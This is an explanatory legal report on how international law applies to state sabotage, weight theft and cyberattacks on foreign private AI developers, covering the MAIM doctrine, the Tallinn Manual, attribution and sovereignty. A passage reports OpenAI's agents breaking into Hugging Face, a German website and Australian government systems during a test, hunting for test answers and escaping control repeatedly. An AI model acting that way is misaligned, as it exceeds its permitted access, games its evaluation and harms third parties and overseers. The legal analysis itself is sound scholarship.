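# International law on state cyber operations against foreign private AI developers

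## The operations at issue and the law that applies to them

International law limits what one state may do to another. In 2013, a UN expert group found that those limits also apply to operations through computer networks. UN member states have endorsed that finding, but they agree much less on where the limits lie. That disagreement now extends to operations against artificial intelligence projects, most of the leading ones being owned by private companies. Strategists discuss in print whether a state should steal from, corrupt or disable such a project in a rival country, either to gain an advantage or because the project is dangerous. A state engages in safety-motivated sabotage when it damages or disrupts an AI project because it believes the project is unsafe.

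### The proposal to sabotage rival projects

The best-known version of the idea appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025), which argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that other states have a reason to stop such a project before it finishes, because a rival that lost control of its system would put every state's survival at risk, while one that kept control would gain enough power to dictate terms to all the others. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They present it both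 as the position that the great powers already occupy and as one worth maintaining.

They also set out an escalation ladder that starts with espionage against the rival's developers. Next is covert sabotage, which leaves a training run with disappointing results and no obvious sign of an attack. After that come overt cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and then physical strikes on the same targets, which they think are probably unnecessary. The top rung is broader hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. It is a little surprising that they place the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) alongside covert sabotage, a rung above ordinary spying. A lawyer might well class it as espionage instead, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

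This kind of deterrence works only if a state knows what its rival is building and how far along it is. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that a state can know this. Intelligence agencies can count chips, computing power and data centers, but these may be poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter as much as a larger data center. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 surprised senior US officials partly because it had needed much less infrastructure than American models. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying itself raises tensions, since the access that lets a state monitor a rival's project also lets it steal the rival's secrets and build superintelligence first.

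If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States could mistake the purchases for a rush to build superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project, and China might retaliate. The United States could also miss a new model architecture altogether and do nothing. Arnold thinks either mistake could be catastrophic.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a problem with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. They also say that most projections give rivals months or years to react once AI systems begin to do AI research on their own. This is a fair defense of MAIM against an unmanaged race, but they still grant that states may well act on bad information. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are less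 favorable to MAIM and also find that it stays stable only if states can see into each other's projects and can reach them. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that China would sabotage American AI development and the United States would back down, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity. This figure is the product of three estimates. Delaney gives a chance of about 70% that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, a 60% chance that, if so, China will take action that sets American AI development back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that, if both happen, the United States will back down before it risks a world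 war. These are one analyst's guesses, but the result is high enough to give the legal question practical importance. Delaney also observes that cyberattacks are already a normal part of relations between states, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the norm.

The strategists have mostly not addressed the law. When three RAND researchers called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the critics had mistaken self-defense for aggression. Coercion and self-defense have legal definitions, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not cite the UN Charter or any other legal rule on the use of force in making their case.

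### Five test operations

The MAIM ladder ranks operations from secret to open and from quiet to violent, which is useful for planning a campaign. Legal rules depend on other facts, such as whether anything broke and on whose territory, and whether the target state lost the freedom to make a choice that was its own. Five hypothetical operations help separate these facts. In each, State A, the acting state, acts against a private AI developer whose data center is in State B, the target state. State A's own intelligence service or armed forces carry out the operation. The two states are at peace, and State B has not consented.

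1. Weight theft. State A copies the weights of the developer's best model. The developer keeps its own copy and its machines run as before, but State A can now run the model too.
2. Covert corruption of training. State A interferes with a training run so that the finished model is worse than it should be. No equipment breaks. The developer has wasted months of computing time and may well blame its own engineers.
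3. Shutdown without physical damage. State A puts a computing cluster out of action for several weeks. Afterwards the machines work again, and the developer does not have to replace a single part.
4. Hardware destruction by cyber means. State A ruins a large number of the developer's chips without anyone entering the building. The developer has to buy new ones.
5. Physical strike. State A hits the data center with a missile or a bomb. The chips are gone, so is the building, and people who worked there may be dead.

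Each case differs from the next in roughly one respect. The second and third both leave the equipment intact, but only in the third does the developer know at once that something has happened. If replacing the chips in the fourth case takes as many weeks as the cluster is offline in the third, the project is delayed equally in both, and the cost in lost business is perhaps the same, but only the fourth involves physical damage. The fourth and fifth can involve exactly the same ruined hardware, but the weapon and the danger to human life differ.

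State A's motive is unspecified in all five cases. The state may want to catch up or stay ahead, or it may sincerely fear what the developer is about to build.

### Where the law comes from

A state violates international law only by breaking a rule that binds it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that courts may not presume restrictions on a state's independence. Lawyers still disagree about how far that principle reaches, but in practice anyone who calls one of the five operations unlawful has to identify the rule it breaks.

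Some rules come from treaties. The most important is the UN Charter of 1945, to which practically every state is a party. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The ban on threats poses a difficulty for a scheme like MAIM, which works by threatening. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". No global treaty governs what states may do to each other by cyber means in peacetime. UN members agreed in 2015 on eleven norms of responsible state behavior, some of which concern critical infrastructure, but the norms are voluntary.

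The rest is customary international law, which is unwritten and binds all states. A customary rule requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. For example, leaving each other's banks alone can become a rule if states do so over time because they think they must, but not if they merely find it convenient. Two of the rules that matter most for AI developers are customary. One is the claimed rule that a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's territorial sovereignty. The other is the rule of non-intervention, which prohibits coercing a state in matters that it is entitled to decide for itself.

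Customary law on cyber operations is hard to establish because states keep the operations secret and seldom admit to them. Victims often stay quiet too, either because they do not want to reveal what they know or because they do the same things themselves. In its 2018 conclusions on identifying custom, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, said that a state's failure to react to a practice can be evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful. This holds only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. In the second test operation, if the developer thinks its training run failed by bad luck, State B has nothing to protest about. Its silence is then not evidence that it accepts the operation as lawful, and many such operations could take place without changing customary law.

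Once lawyers have identified a rule, they work step by step through the same Commission's articles on state responsibility, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary international law.

The first requirement is attribution, which means that the conduct must count as the state's own. The acts of a state's organs, such as its army or spy agency, always do. The acts of private hackers do if the hackers worked on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This report assumes attribution for the five test operations, but it would have to be established for real ones. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter even if nobody can trace the sabotage to its source. However, a target state that cannot show who acted cannot hold anyone legally responsible.

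Second, the conduct must breach an obligation that binds the state. These obligations come from the Charter, other treaties and custom, not from the articles themselves. The articles also add no general requirement of bad intent, so a state can breach an obligation even if it acts for good reasons, unless the particular rule makes purpose relevant.

The third step is to ask whether an excuse applies. The articles list six circumstances in which a state is not responsible for what would otherwise be a breach. Consent is one of them, but the target of sabotage has not given it. Three others could matter to a state that sabotages an AI project: self-defense; countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts short of force in response to another state's earlier breach; and necessity, a narrow plea that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril.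 If a safety motive matters legally, it matters mostly at this step. The quality of the acting state's information also matters mostly here, so Arnold's doubts about what rivals can observe raise a legal problem as well as a strategic one.

If no excuse applies, the acting state must stop and must make full reparation.

### The Tallinn Manual

Most of the judgments that lawyers apply to cyber operations come from older kinds of dispute. The International Court of Justice developed its views on sovereignty and intervention in cases about naval mines in the Corfu Channel and American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The *Tallinn Manual* is the most influential attempt to work out what those judgments mean for a data center. It comes from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training center in the Estonian capital. The first edition, published in 2013,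 dealt with cyber warfare. Nineteen experts in international law wrote the second, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which came out in 2017 and added the law of peacetime, including sovereignty, intervention and state responsibility. Both editions consist of numbered rules with commentary that records where the experts disagreed.

The Tallinn Manual is not law, although it looks like a code and people sometimes cite it as one. The experts wrote in a personal capacity, and the text expresses their views, not those of NATO or any government. Under the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the writings of scholars are only a "subsidiary means" of determining what the law is. The drafters consulted governments (some 50, according to Defense Daily), but a government that comments on a draft has not thereby agreed to it. At the 2017 launch, a foreign minister said that only states can give binding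 guidance. If the Manual describes a rule correctly, that rule binds because of the practice and beliefs of states, not because it appears in the Manual.

A third edition of the Tallinn Manual has been in preparation since 2021 and was planned to take five years. CCDCOE invited experts around the world to suggest how the 2017 rules should change in light of state practice since then. Drafting was probably still under way in June 2025, when the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice published *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), a notice about the two lawyers' new material on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The 2017 text is still the usual point of reference for arguments about sovereignty or the use of force.

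### Whether states use the Manual's rules

The Manual's standing therefore depends on whether states act and speak as if its rules were right. Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, tested this on eleven cyber incidents that occurred after the first edition. They compared how states acted and reacted in each case with what one would expect from the Manual's rules.

One of the cases resembles an operation against AI developers because the victims were mostly private companies. Hackers with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard bombarded the websites of American banks, and one of them got into the systems of a small dam in New York State. The United States asked other countries for help against the attacks, and in March 2016 it announced criminal charges against seven Iranians. The American officials whom Efrony and Shany quote on the charges talked about crimes and sabotage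 of the country's financial institutions, but in those statements they did not accuse Iran of violating American sovereignty or breaking any other rule of international law.

Efrony and Shany drew three findings from the eleven cases. It was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Manual's rules. States differed in how much they wanted legal certainty in cyberspace. The growing need to respond to cyberattacks together might in time make the rules more attractive to states, since governments that want to act jointly need a shared account of what the other side did wrong.

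Eleven publicly known incidents are a small sample, and probably not a typical one. Governments' silence about the law is also hard to interpret. A government that prosecutes foreign hackers under its own criminal law without mentioning sovereignty may believe that no rule of sovereignty applies, or it may believe that one does but prefer not to say so because it uses hackers itself. Efrony and Shany cite a 2014 Senate hearing at which Admiral Michael Rogers, about to take over US Cyber Command, testified that the American criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. Rogers also expected other countries to apply different thresholds for what counts as force. Case studies of public behavior cannot establish which explanation for a government's silence is correct, but they do show that in 2018 nobody could point to a body of state practice that plainly confirmed the Manual.

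*Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer's reply to the study, raises a different difficulty. The Manual's drafters set out to state the *lex lata*, the law as it is, which for the first edition meant the law as of June 2012. It is therefore a bit odd to ask whether states have "accepted" the rules. Either the drafters described existing law correctly, in which case states were already bound, or they did not. But the description can become outdated, and states' later statements are the best evidence of whether it has.

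States have said much more about how international law applies in cyberspace since Efrony and Shany wrote. Official legal statements were then so scarce that single speeches carried great weight, such as the one Harold Koh gave for the US State Department in 2012 or the British attorney general's of May 2018. A UN group of government experts had tried and failed to write a common report in 2017. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, an article for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), counts 37 states with published positions by October 2026. The African Union and the European Union each adopted a common position in 2024. The University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* describes a handbook to help governments write their own, which the university, CCDCOE and the foreign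 ministries of Estonia and Japan spent a year preparing.

These documents are stronger evidence of law than the Manual, because a government's public statement of what it thinks the law requires is the plainest form of *opinio juris*. Still, 37 states are about a fifth of the UN's 193 members, and customary law requires general practice. More positions also do not necessarily mean more agreement. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age*, written after a 2026 conference on cyber conflict, gives the example of how much harm a cyber operation must do to count as an "attack" in the law of armed conflict. The Tallinn experts could not agree on this, and the states that have since addressed it have not agreed either.

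## Does it matter that the developer is a private company?

The rules that the five test operations might break are obligations that State A owes to State B, and a private developer can neither enforce nor waive them. But a state has authority over the people and computers on its territory, even when the computers are privately owned. *Scenario 05* of the *International cyber law: interactive toolkit* applies this principle to a series of invented hacks on banks and businesses. An operation serious enough to violate State B's sovereignty therefore does so whether it targets a company's servers or a ministry's.

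Private ownership still complicates matters because a company can have ties to several states, and only some of them can complain when another state attacks it. It can also be hard to say whose conduct is at issue, both when the attackers are private hackers and when the developer itself is doing something dangerous.

A company can rarely sue the state behind a cyber operation, because states are generally immune from suit in each other's courts. In 2017 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Ethiopia by a man who accused its government of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware. He relied on an exception to immunity that covers only wrongs that occur entirely in the United States, and part of the alleged operation took place abroad. A developer whose model weights were stolen by foreign spies would probably have the same problem, so it depends on a government to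 pursue the matter on its behalf.

### Which state can complain

The state where the servers are located has the clearest claim. Its complaint is about its own territory, so the company's nationality is irrelevant.

The state where the company is incorporated has a different claim, called diplomatic protection. The International Law Commission's *2006 Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection*, cited here from an unofficial copy by the Centre for International Law, defines this as one state holding another responsible, by peaceful means, for a wrongful act that injured one of its nationals, including companies. The state has the right to do this but no duty. The articles only recommend that it consider acting, take the injured person's views into account and give that person any compensation it obtains.

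The leading case on corporate nationality concerns Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company that did business in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium took Spain to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who said that the Spanish authorities had left their shares worthless. The ICJ (1970) held that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. A company ordinarily has the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed and where it has its registered office, here Canada. The shareholders had lost money, but the rights that Spain had allegedly infringed were the company's.

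The 2006 articles make an exception for some companies that are incorporated in one state but run from another. If nationals of another state control the company, it does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and its management and financial control are both in another state, that state counts as its state of nationality. This matters for AI because large technology groups often incorporate a holding company in a convenient jurisdiction. Alibaba's listed parent, for example, is a Cayman Islands company with its headquarters in Hangzhou. Under the ordinary rule, the United Kingdom would be entitled to protect it, because the United Kingdom conducts the islands' foreign relations. The exception might point to China instead, but that depends on who controls a company with shareholders all over the world. Alibaba's operating companies in China are Chinese under either rule.

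States whose residents only lose a service are in an even weaker position. The ICJ compared the Belgian shareholders to creditors, who may lose money when someone wrongs their debtor but do not get a claim of their own. By the same reasoning, if the shutdown in the third test operation interrupts a developer's service in forty countries, the interruption alone does not give each of their governments a claim. A government does have a claim if the operation breaks something on its territory, for instance because malware spreads to computers there. It may also have one if the outage stops it from doing what only governments do. The Tallinn experts thought, for example, that interfering with data or services needed for an election would violate sovereignty.

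The Court also said that states owe a few obligations to all other states, and gave the outlawing of aggression as an example. If the missile strike in the fifth operation amounts to aggression, any state can demand that it stop, but a state that the strike did not injure cannot claim compensation for itself.

### A US company's cluster in a Gulf state

Suppose that an American developer trains its next model in a Gulf state, using a building and chips owned by a local company. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced an arrangement of this kind in May 2025, for a large computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. If State A ruins the chips by cyber means, the target state for legal purposes is the Gulf state, even though the developer is American. The Gulf state can complain of both the damage on its territory and the loss to the local company, which is its national.

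The American claim depends on what State A damaged. If State A ruins only the chips, the developer is a customer whose supplier can no longer deliver, and its position is close to that of the creditors in the ICJ's example. If State A steals or corrupts the weights, the property is the developer's and the United States has a better case. But foreign companies often set up a local subsidiary to run such projects. If the subsidiary owns the weights or the cluster, the injured company is a Gulf company and the American parent is only a shareholder. The 2006 articles let a shareholder's state bring a claim if the company has ceased to exist for a reason unrelated to the injury, or if the state that caused the injury had itself required the company to incorporate there. Neither exception applies here. Any requirement to incorporate locally would have come from the Gulf state, not State A.

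Even if the developer owns everything directly, the United States would still have to identify an obligation that State A owed to it, because diplomatic protection is only a way to pursue a breach. The obligations in *Barcelona Traction* arise when a state admits foreign companies or investments into its own territory. State A never admitted this developer, and the cluster is in a third country. The sovereignty rule does not obviously help the United States either, because the cluster is not on American territory. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ considered an American-owned tanker that had struck a mine in 1987. The ship did not fly the American flag, and the Court held that an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. The comparison is inexact because a data center has no flag, but it does not favor a state that wants to treat a strike on its companies' property abroad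 as a strike on itself.

The United States would at least not have to send the developer to State A's courts first. A state must normally wait until its national has exhausted legal remedies in the state that caused the injury, but the Centre for International Law text makes an exception where the injured person had no relevant connection with that state, and a developer hacked from abroad has usually done nothing to create one. The requirement does not apply to the Gulf state when its complaint is mainly about its own territory.

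So the government with the strongest reason to respond may have the weakest legal claim. The Gulf state, meanwhile, may prefer not to quarrel with State A. It could even consent to the operation, and then its complaint about sovereignty disappears. A developer that moves its training abroad for cheap power therefore also changes which government has the main say over its legal protection, which is perhaps not something that developers think about when they choose a site. (Wartime strikes on Gulf data centers raise a separate body of law.)

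### When a hacker's act is a state's act

All of these claims require that the operation was the act of a state. This is easiest to establish when soldiers or intelligence officers carried it out. Under the articles of the International Law Commission (2001), a state is responsible for what they do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the interactive toolkit's scenario, investigators trace some of the attacks to two military cyber officers, and their government says they acted on their own outside working hours. The state is still responsible, because the officers acted by virtue of their official position.

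The same scenario includes a hacker group that names itself after the suspected state and shares its politics. Most of the group's activity comes from that state's territory, and a little of the malicious traffic comes from the network of the state's general staff. According to the analysis, these links are not enough, because they do not establish that the state instructed, directed or controlled the group.

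Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for what the group does. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the ICJ considered whether the United States was responsible for everything the contras, the rebels it armed and financed, did. The court required "effective control" over the particular operations in which the violations occurred and found no proof of that. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred "overall control", which a state has over an organized group if it supports the group and also helps to plan its activities.

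The choice between the overall control and effective control tests could decide a case of training corruption. Suppose State A's intelligence service pays and equips a hacker group and helps plan the group's general campaign against foreign AI companies, but the group chooses which training run to corrupt. The corruption is State A's act under the overall control test, but probably not under the effective control test. The ICJ repeated its stricter effective control test in 2007, and Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have adopted it for cyber operations, so it is the safer guide for now.

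A state that stays just below the threshold can still be responsible for its own conduct. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, even though it did not attribute all of their conduct to the United States. State A would likewise be responsible for supplying money and malware if doing so broke a rule of international law.

International law sets no single standard of evidence for attributing a cyber operation to a state, and many governments say they have no duty to publish their evidence. They are expected only to act reasonably. But according to the toolkit, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong government commits a wrongful act itself, even if its mistake was reasonable.

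### The Sony Pictures hack of 2014

The best precedent for a state attack on a private company is the November 2014 hack of Sony Pictures Entertainment, a film studio in California. Hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace stole unreleased films, employees' personal records and executives' emails, and published much of it. They also wiped data from thousands of computers, and the studio had to take its whole network offline. The apparent reason was *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. After the hackers threatened cinemas, Sony canceled the film's planned release, then showed it in fewer cinemas and online.

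On December 19, the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible. It cited similarities to malware and internet addresses it had previously linked to North Korea, and said it was withholding other evidence to protect its sources. North Korea denied involvement, and some private security researchers were not persuaded, but the US government did not change its conclusion.

American officials treated the hack as a matter between states from the start, although the only direct victim was a business. The FBI described it as "outside the bounds of acceptable state behavior". The homeland security secretary called it an attack on freedom of expression as well as on a company. President Obama called it "cyber vandalism" rather than an act of war, but promised a proportional response. In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organizations and ten individuals. In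 2018 it unsealed criminal charges against a North Korean programmer.

Officials did not identify a rule of international law that North Korea had broken. The sanctions and criminal charge don't imply one either, because states are generally free to impose sanctions of this kind even when no international law has been broken, and a criminal charge rests on domestic law. In an article that December, Michael Schmitt, the American lawyer who directed the Tallinn Manual project, wrote that the damage fell short of an armed attack, so the United States could not use force in self-defense. But he thought it reasonable to say that a state violates another's sovereignty when it manipulates computers or plants malware there, and that the United States could take countermeasures if North Korea was behind the hack. It is less clear whether the hack was also a prohibited intervention, since the hackers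 pressured a studio and not the government.

For AI developers, the Sony hack is close to a combination of weight theft and shutdown without physical damage. It also fits the rules on corporate nationality. The studio was an American company with computers in the United States, so the United States had both a territorial and a corporate claim. Its parent, Sony Corporation, was Japanese, which put Japan in roughly the position of Belgium in *Barcelona Traction*. The United States did not clearly state what the law was, so the case shows that a government will take up a private company's cause but not much about the legal limits.

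### When a developer's conduct is its own state's

A state that sabotages a dangerous AI project may want to argue that the target state broke the law first. To do that, it has to attribute the developer's conduct to the target state.

The same tests apply, and they are hard to meet. A company does not become part of the state because the state subsidizes it, buys its products or calls it a national champion. In *Nicaragua*, even "heavy subsidies" to an armed group were not enough. State ownership is not enough either. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its state-owned oil company when nobody had shown that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure.

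A developer's conduct becomes the state's if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, for example by running cyber operations for the armed forces. It also becomes the state's if the government orders or directs the specific act, or adopts the conduct afterwards. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided to maintain it, and the ICJ held that this made the occupation Iran's own act. Ordinary praise is not enough, so a minister who congratulates a company on its new model has not adopted whatever the company did to build it.

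Even if a government orders a company to train a very powerful model, the complaining state still has to identify an obligation that forbids the training. A state may also have a duty to restrain private developers who endanger other countries. Breaching that duty would be the government's own failure and would not make the company's acts those of the state.

### Distillation with "government awareness"

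Two events in 2026 tested these limits. In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies had been extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection.

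The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is well short of what the law requires, because knowing about private conduct is not the same as instructing, directing or controlling it. The agencies did not describe an order from Beijing. The section of their document headed "Attribution" identifies which companies sent the requests, which is how security analysts use the word. A lawyer would still have to show that those companies were acting for the state.

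Even if evidence showed that China had ordered the campaigns, making them its own acts, it would be uncertain which international obligation they broke. The agencies complained that the companies had violated the American developers' terms of use, which are contracts with private firms. The campaigns also differ from weight theft, since distillation copies a model's behavior without taking its weights. The companies gained access by disguising who they were, and then asked the models questions. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate steps, all for American companies: detecting the requests, subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, and sharing information with each other.

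### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

No human ordered the other intrusion. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking abilities, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI wrote in its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

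The intrusion at Hugging Face was not an act of the United States. An AI agent is not a person or an organ of a state, so its conduct can be attributed to a state only through whoever deployed it. OpenAI, a private company, deployed these agents, and nothing in its account suggests that the government instructed it to attack anyone. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion until July 20, so the government could hardly have been directing the intrusion through the company.

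No American authority has adopted the agents' conduct either. An advocacy group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The state of California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Both suits concern OpenAI's responsibility under domestic law, not the responsibility of the United States under international law. But international law treats the acts of a state or province as acts of the whole country, so California's suit against the developer is the only act here that is clearly attributable to the United States.

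OpenAI's agents also took over a German website and got into Australian government systems. Those intrusions crossed borders, unlike the incident between the two American companies, but they were still not acts of the United States, for the same reason. The danger was probably greater in the five days before OpenAI came forward. If the victim had been a company in a rival country, its government could have mistaken the intrusion for an American intelligence operation and retaliated against the wrong party.

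Tsvetelina van Benthem points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026) that such incidents may also come to involve states directly. In her example, a government's defensive AI system attacks another country's computers without its operators' knowledge, and the government could not then blame a private company. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argues that a state that deploys AI cyber tools is responsible for effects it could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not it intended them. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has told California it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, so a government that deploys similar agents could hardly claim that another escape was unforeseeable.

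## When an intrusion violates territorial sovereignty

Once an operation counts as State A's act, a lawyer has to identify the obligation it broke. For most hacking, the only realistic candidate is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory. Hostile cyber operations seldom reach the thresholds for the rules on intervention and force, as Schmitt and Vihul pointed out in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017).

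If State A violates State B's sovereignty merely by getting into a computer there, all five test operations are unlawful. If a violation also requires some harm, State A may be able to steal a model's weights without breaking any rule.

### Rule or principle

States agree that sovereignty matters in cyberspace, but they disagree about whether it is a binding rule or only a principle behind other rules. If it is a rule, a state that violates it is responsible even if it has broken no other rule. If it is only a principle, it underlies the prohibitions on force and coercive intervention, and a state that respects those prohibitions has done nothing unlawful.

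Corn and Taylor argued in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017) that sovereignty is only a principle, not a binding rule. Gary Corn was then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command and Robert Taylor had been a senior lawyer at the Pentagon, though both wrote in a personal capacity. They started from the *Lotus* presumption that states may do whatever no rule forbids, and found too little state practice or *opinio juris* to support a rule against operations that fall short of intervention. States have long sent spies onto each other's territory, and Corn and Taylor described it as widely accepted that international law does not forbid spying. States have also made different rules for air, sea and space. An aircraft that enters foreign airspace without permission commits a serious violation, a ship may often cross foreign territorial waters, and a satellite may pass over any country. Corn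 and Taylor concluded that no single rule of sovereignty governs all these cases, and that states have yet to decide how the principle applies to computer networks. They also worried that a strict rule would stop the United States from disrupting Islamic State's servers in third countries.

Schmitt and Vihul replied in the same symposium that courts had repeatedly found violations of sovereignty as such. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held that the British navy had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping Albania's waters for mines, without calling the sweep an intervention or a use of force. In 2015, the court held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops there, and saw no need to decide whether this was also a use of force. Corn and Taylor had already said that such cases all involved a substantial military presence or control of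 territory, which is far more than hacking requires.

Schmitt and Vihul also accused Corn and Taylor of inconsistency for writing that states must consider the sovereignty of the countries where they operate. A duty to consider sovereignty, Schmitt and Vihul replied, is already a legal duty. But that duty is weaker than a duty not to violate sovereignty.

The *Lotus* judgment does not settle the matter, because both sides can quote it. Roguski, in *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, points to a passage saying that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A state is therefore presumed free to act on its own territory but not on another state's. A hacker who sits in one country and changes files in another is arguably acting in both.

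Schmitt and Vihul have the better argument that sovereignty is a rule states can violate. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held Nicaragua responsible for violating Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on its territory, which is hard to explain if sovereignty is only a principle. But copying a file remotely is very different from those acts, and the judgments do not establish how much a remote operation must do before it violates the rule.

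### Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual

Under Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a State "must not conduct cyber operations that violate the sovereignty of another State." Because this wording is nearly circular, the commentary is needed to explain what counts as a violation. There, the 19 experts set out two grounds: the degree to which the operation infringes the target state's territorial integrity, and interference with, or usurpation of, inherently governmental functions.

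Whether a remote operation violates territorial integrity depends on the severity of its effects. The experts agreed that an operation with physical consequences violates sovereignty, by analogy with physical acts on foreign soil. They agreed that the same is true of an operation that leaves a system unable to function until someone physically repairs it, for example by replacing hard drives. Schmitt and Vihul give the example of a server park, which stops working whether an attacker destroys it or permanently disables it remotely. They thought that the Sony hack, if a state was behind it, violated sovereignty on this ground.

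The experts did not agree on whether operations below that threshold violate sovereignty. These include operations that cause less severe losses of functionality, operations that affect only data, and malware that has been placed in a system but is not yet active. Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) recounts the disagreement over data.

The other ground requires no damage, only interference with a function of government, such as elections, tax collection or key national defense activities. A private company's training run is not a function of government, so this ground will rarely help an AI developer's home state. It might help State B if its armed forces already depended on the developer's model and State A corrupted an update to it. The argument would be harder to make if State B only hoped to buy the model.

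The attacker's location also matters. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 02*, which analyzes a hypothetical spying operation against a foreign ministry, agents who carry out part of the operation inside the target state may violate its sovereignty by being there. So State B has a stronger claim if State A's agent walks into the data center and copies the weights to a drive than if the same agent copies them from an office in State A, even though the developer loses the same file in both cases.

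### What states have said

France has taken the strictest view of any major cyber power. Its defense ministry stated in September 2019 that a breach of sovereignty occurs whenever a state mounts a cyberattack on French systems or produces any effects on French territory by digital means, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of France (2019)*. Kenny (2021), in *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty*, notes that the ministry defines a cyberattack to include action intended to damage the confidentiality of data, which would cover copying a secret file. But the ministry was not entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the same document it said only that unauthorized penetration "may constitute, at the least, a breach of sovereignty". Iran took a similar position in 2020.

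The African Union adopted its common position on January 29, 2024, on behalf of 55 member states. The text, available in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, treats any unauthorized access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state as unlawful and expressly rejects a minimum threshold of harm. The African Union rejects a threshold partly because states differ greatly in technical ability, so a rule that tolerates harmless intrusions would mostly benefit the strongest states. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this position "pure" sovereignty, as opposed to "relative" sovereignty, under which a violation depends on the intrusion's effects.

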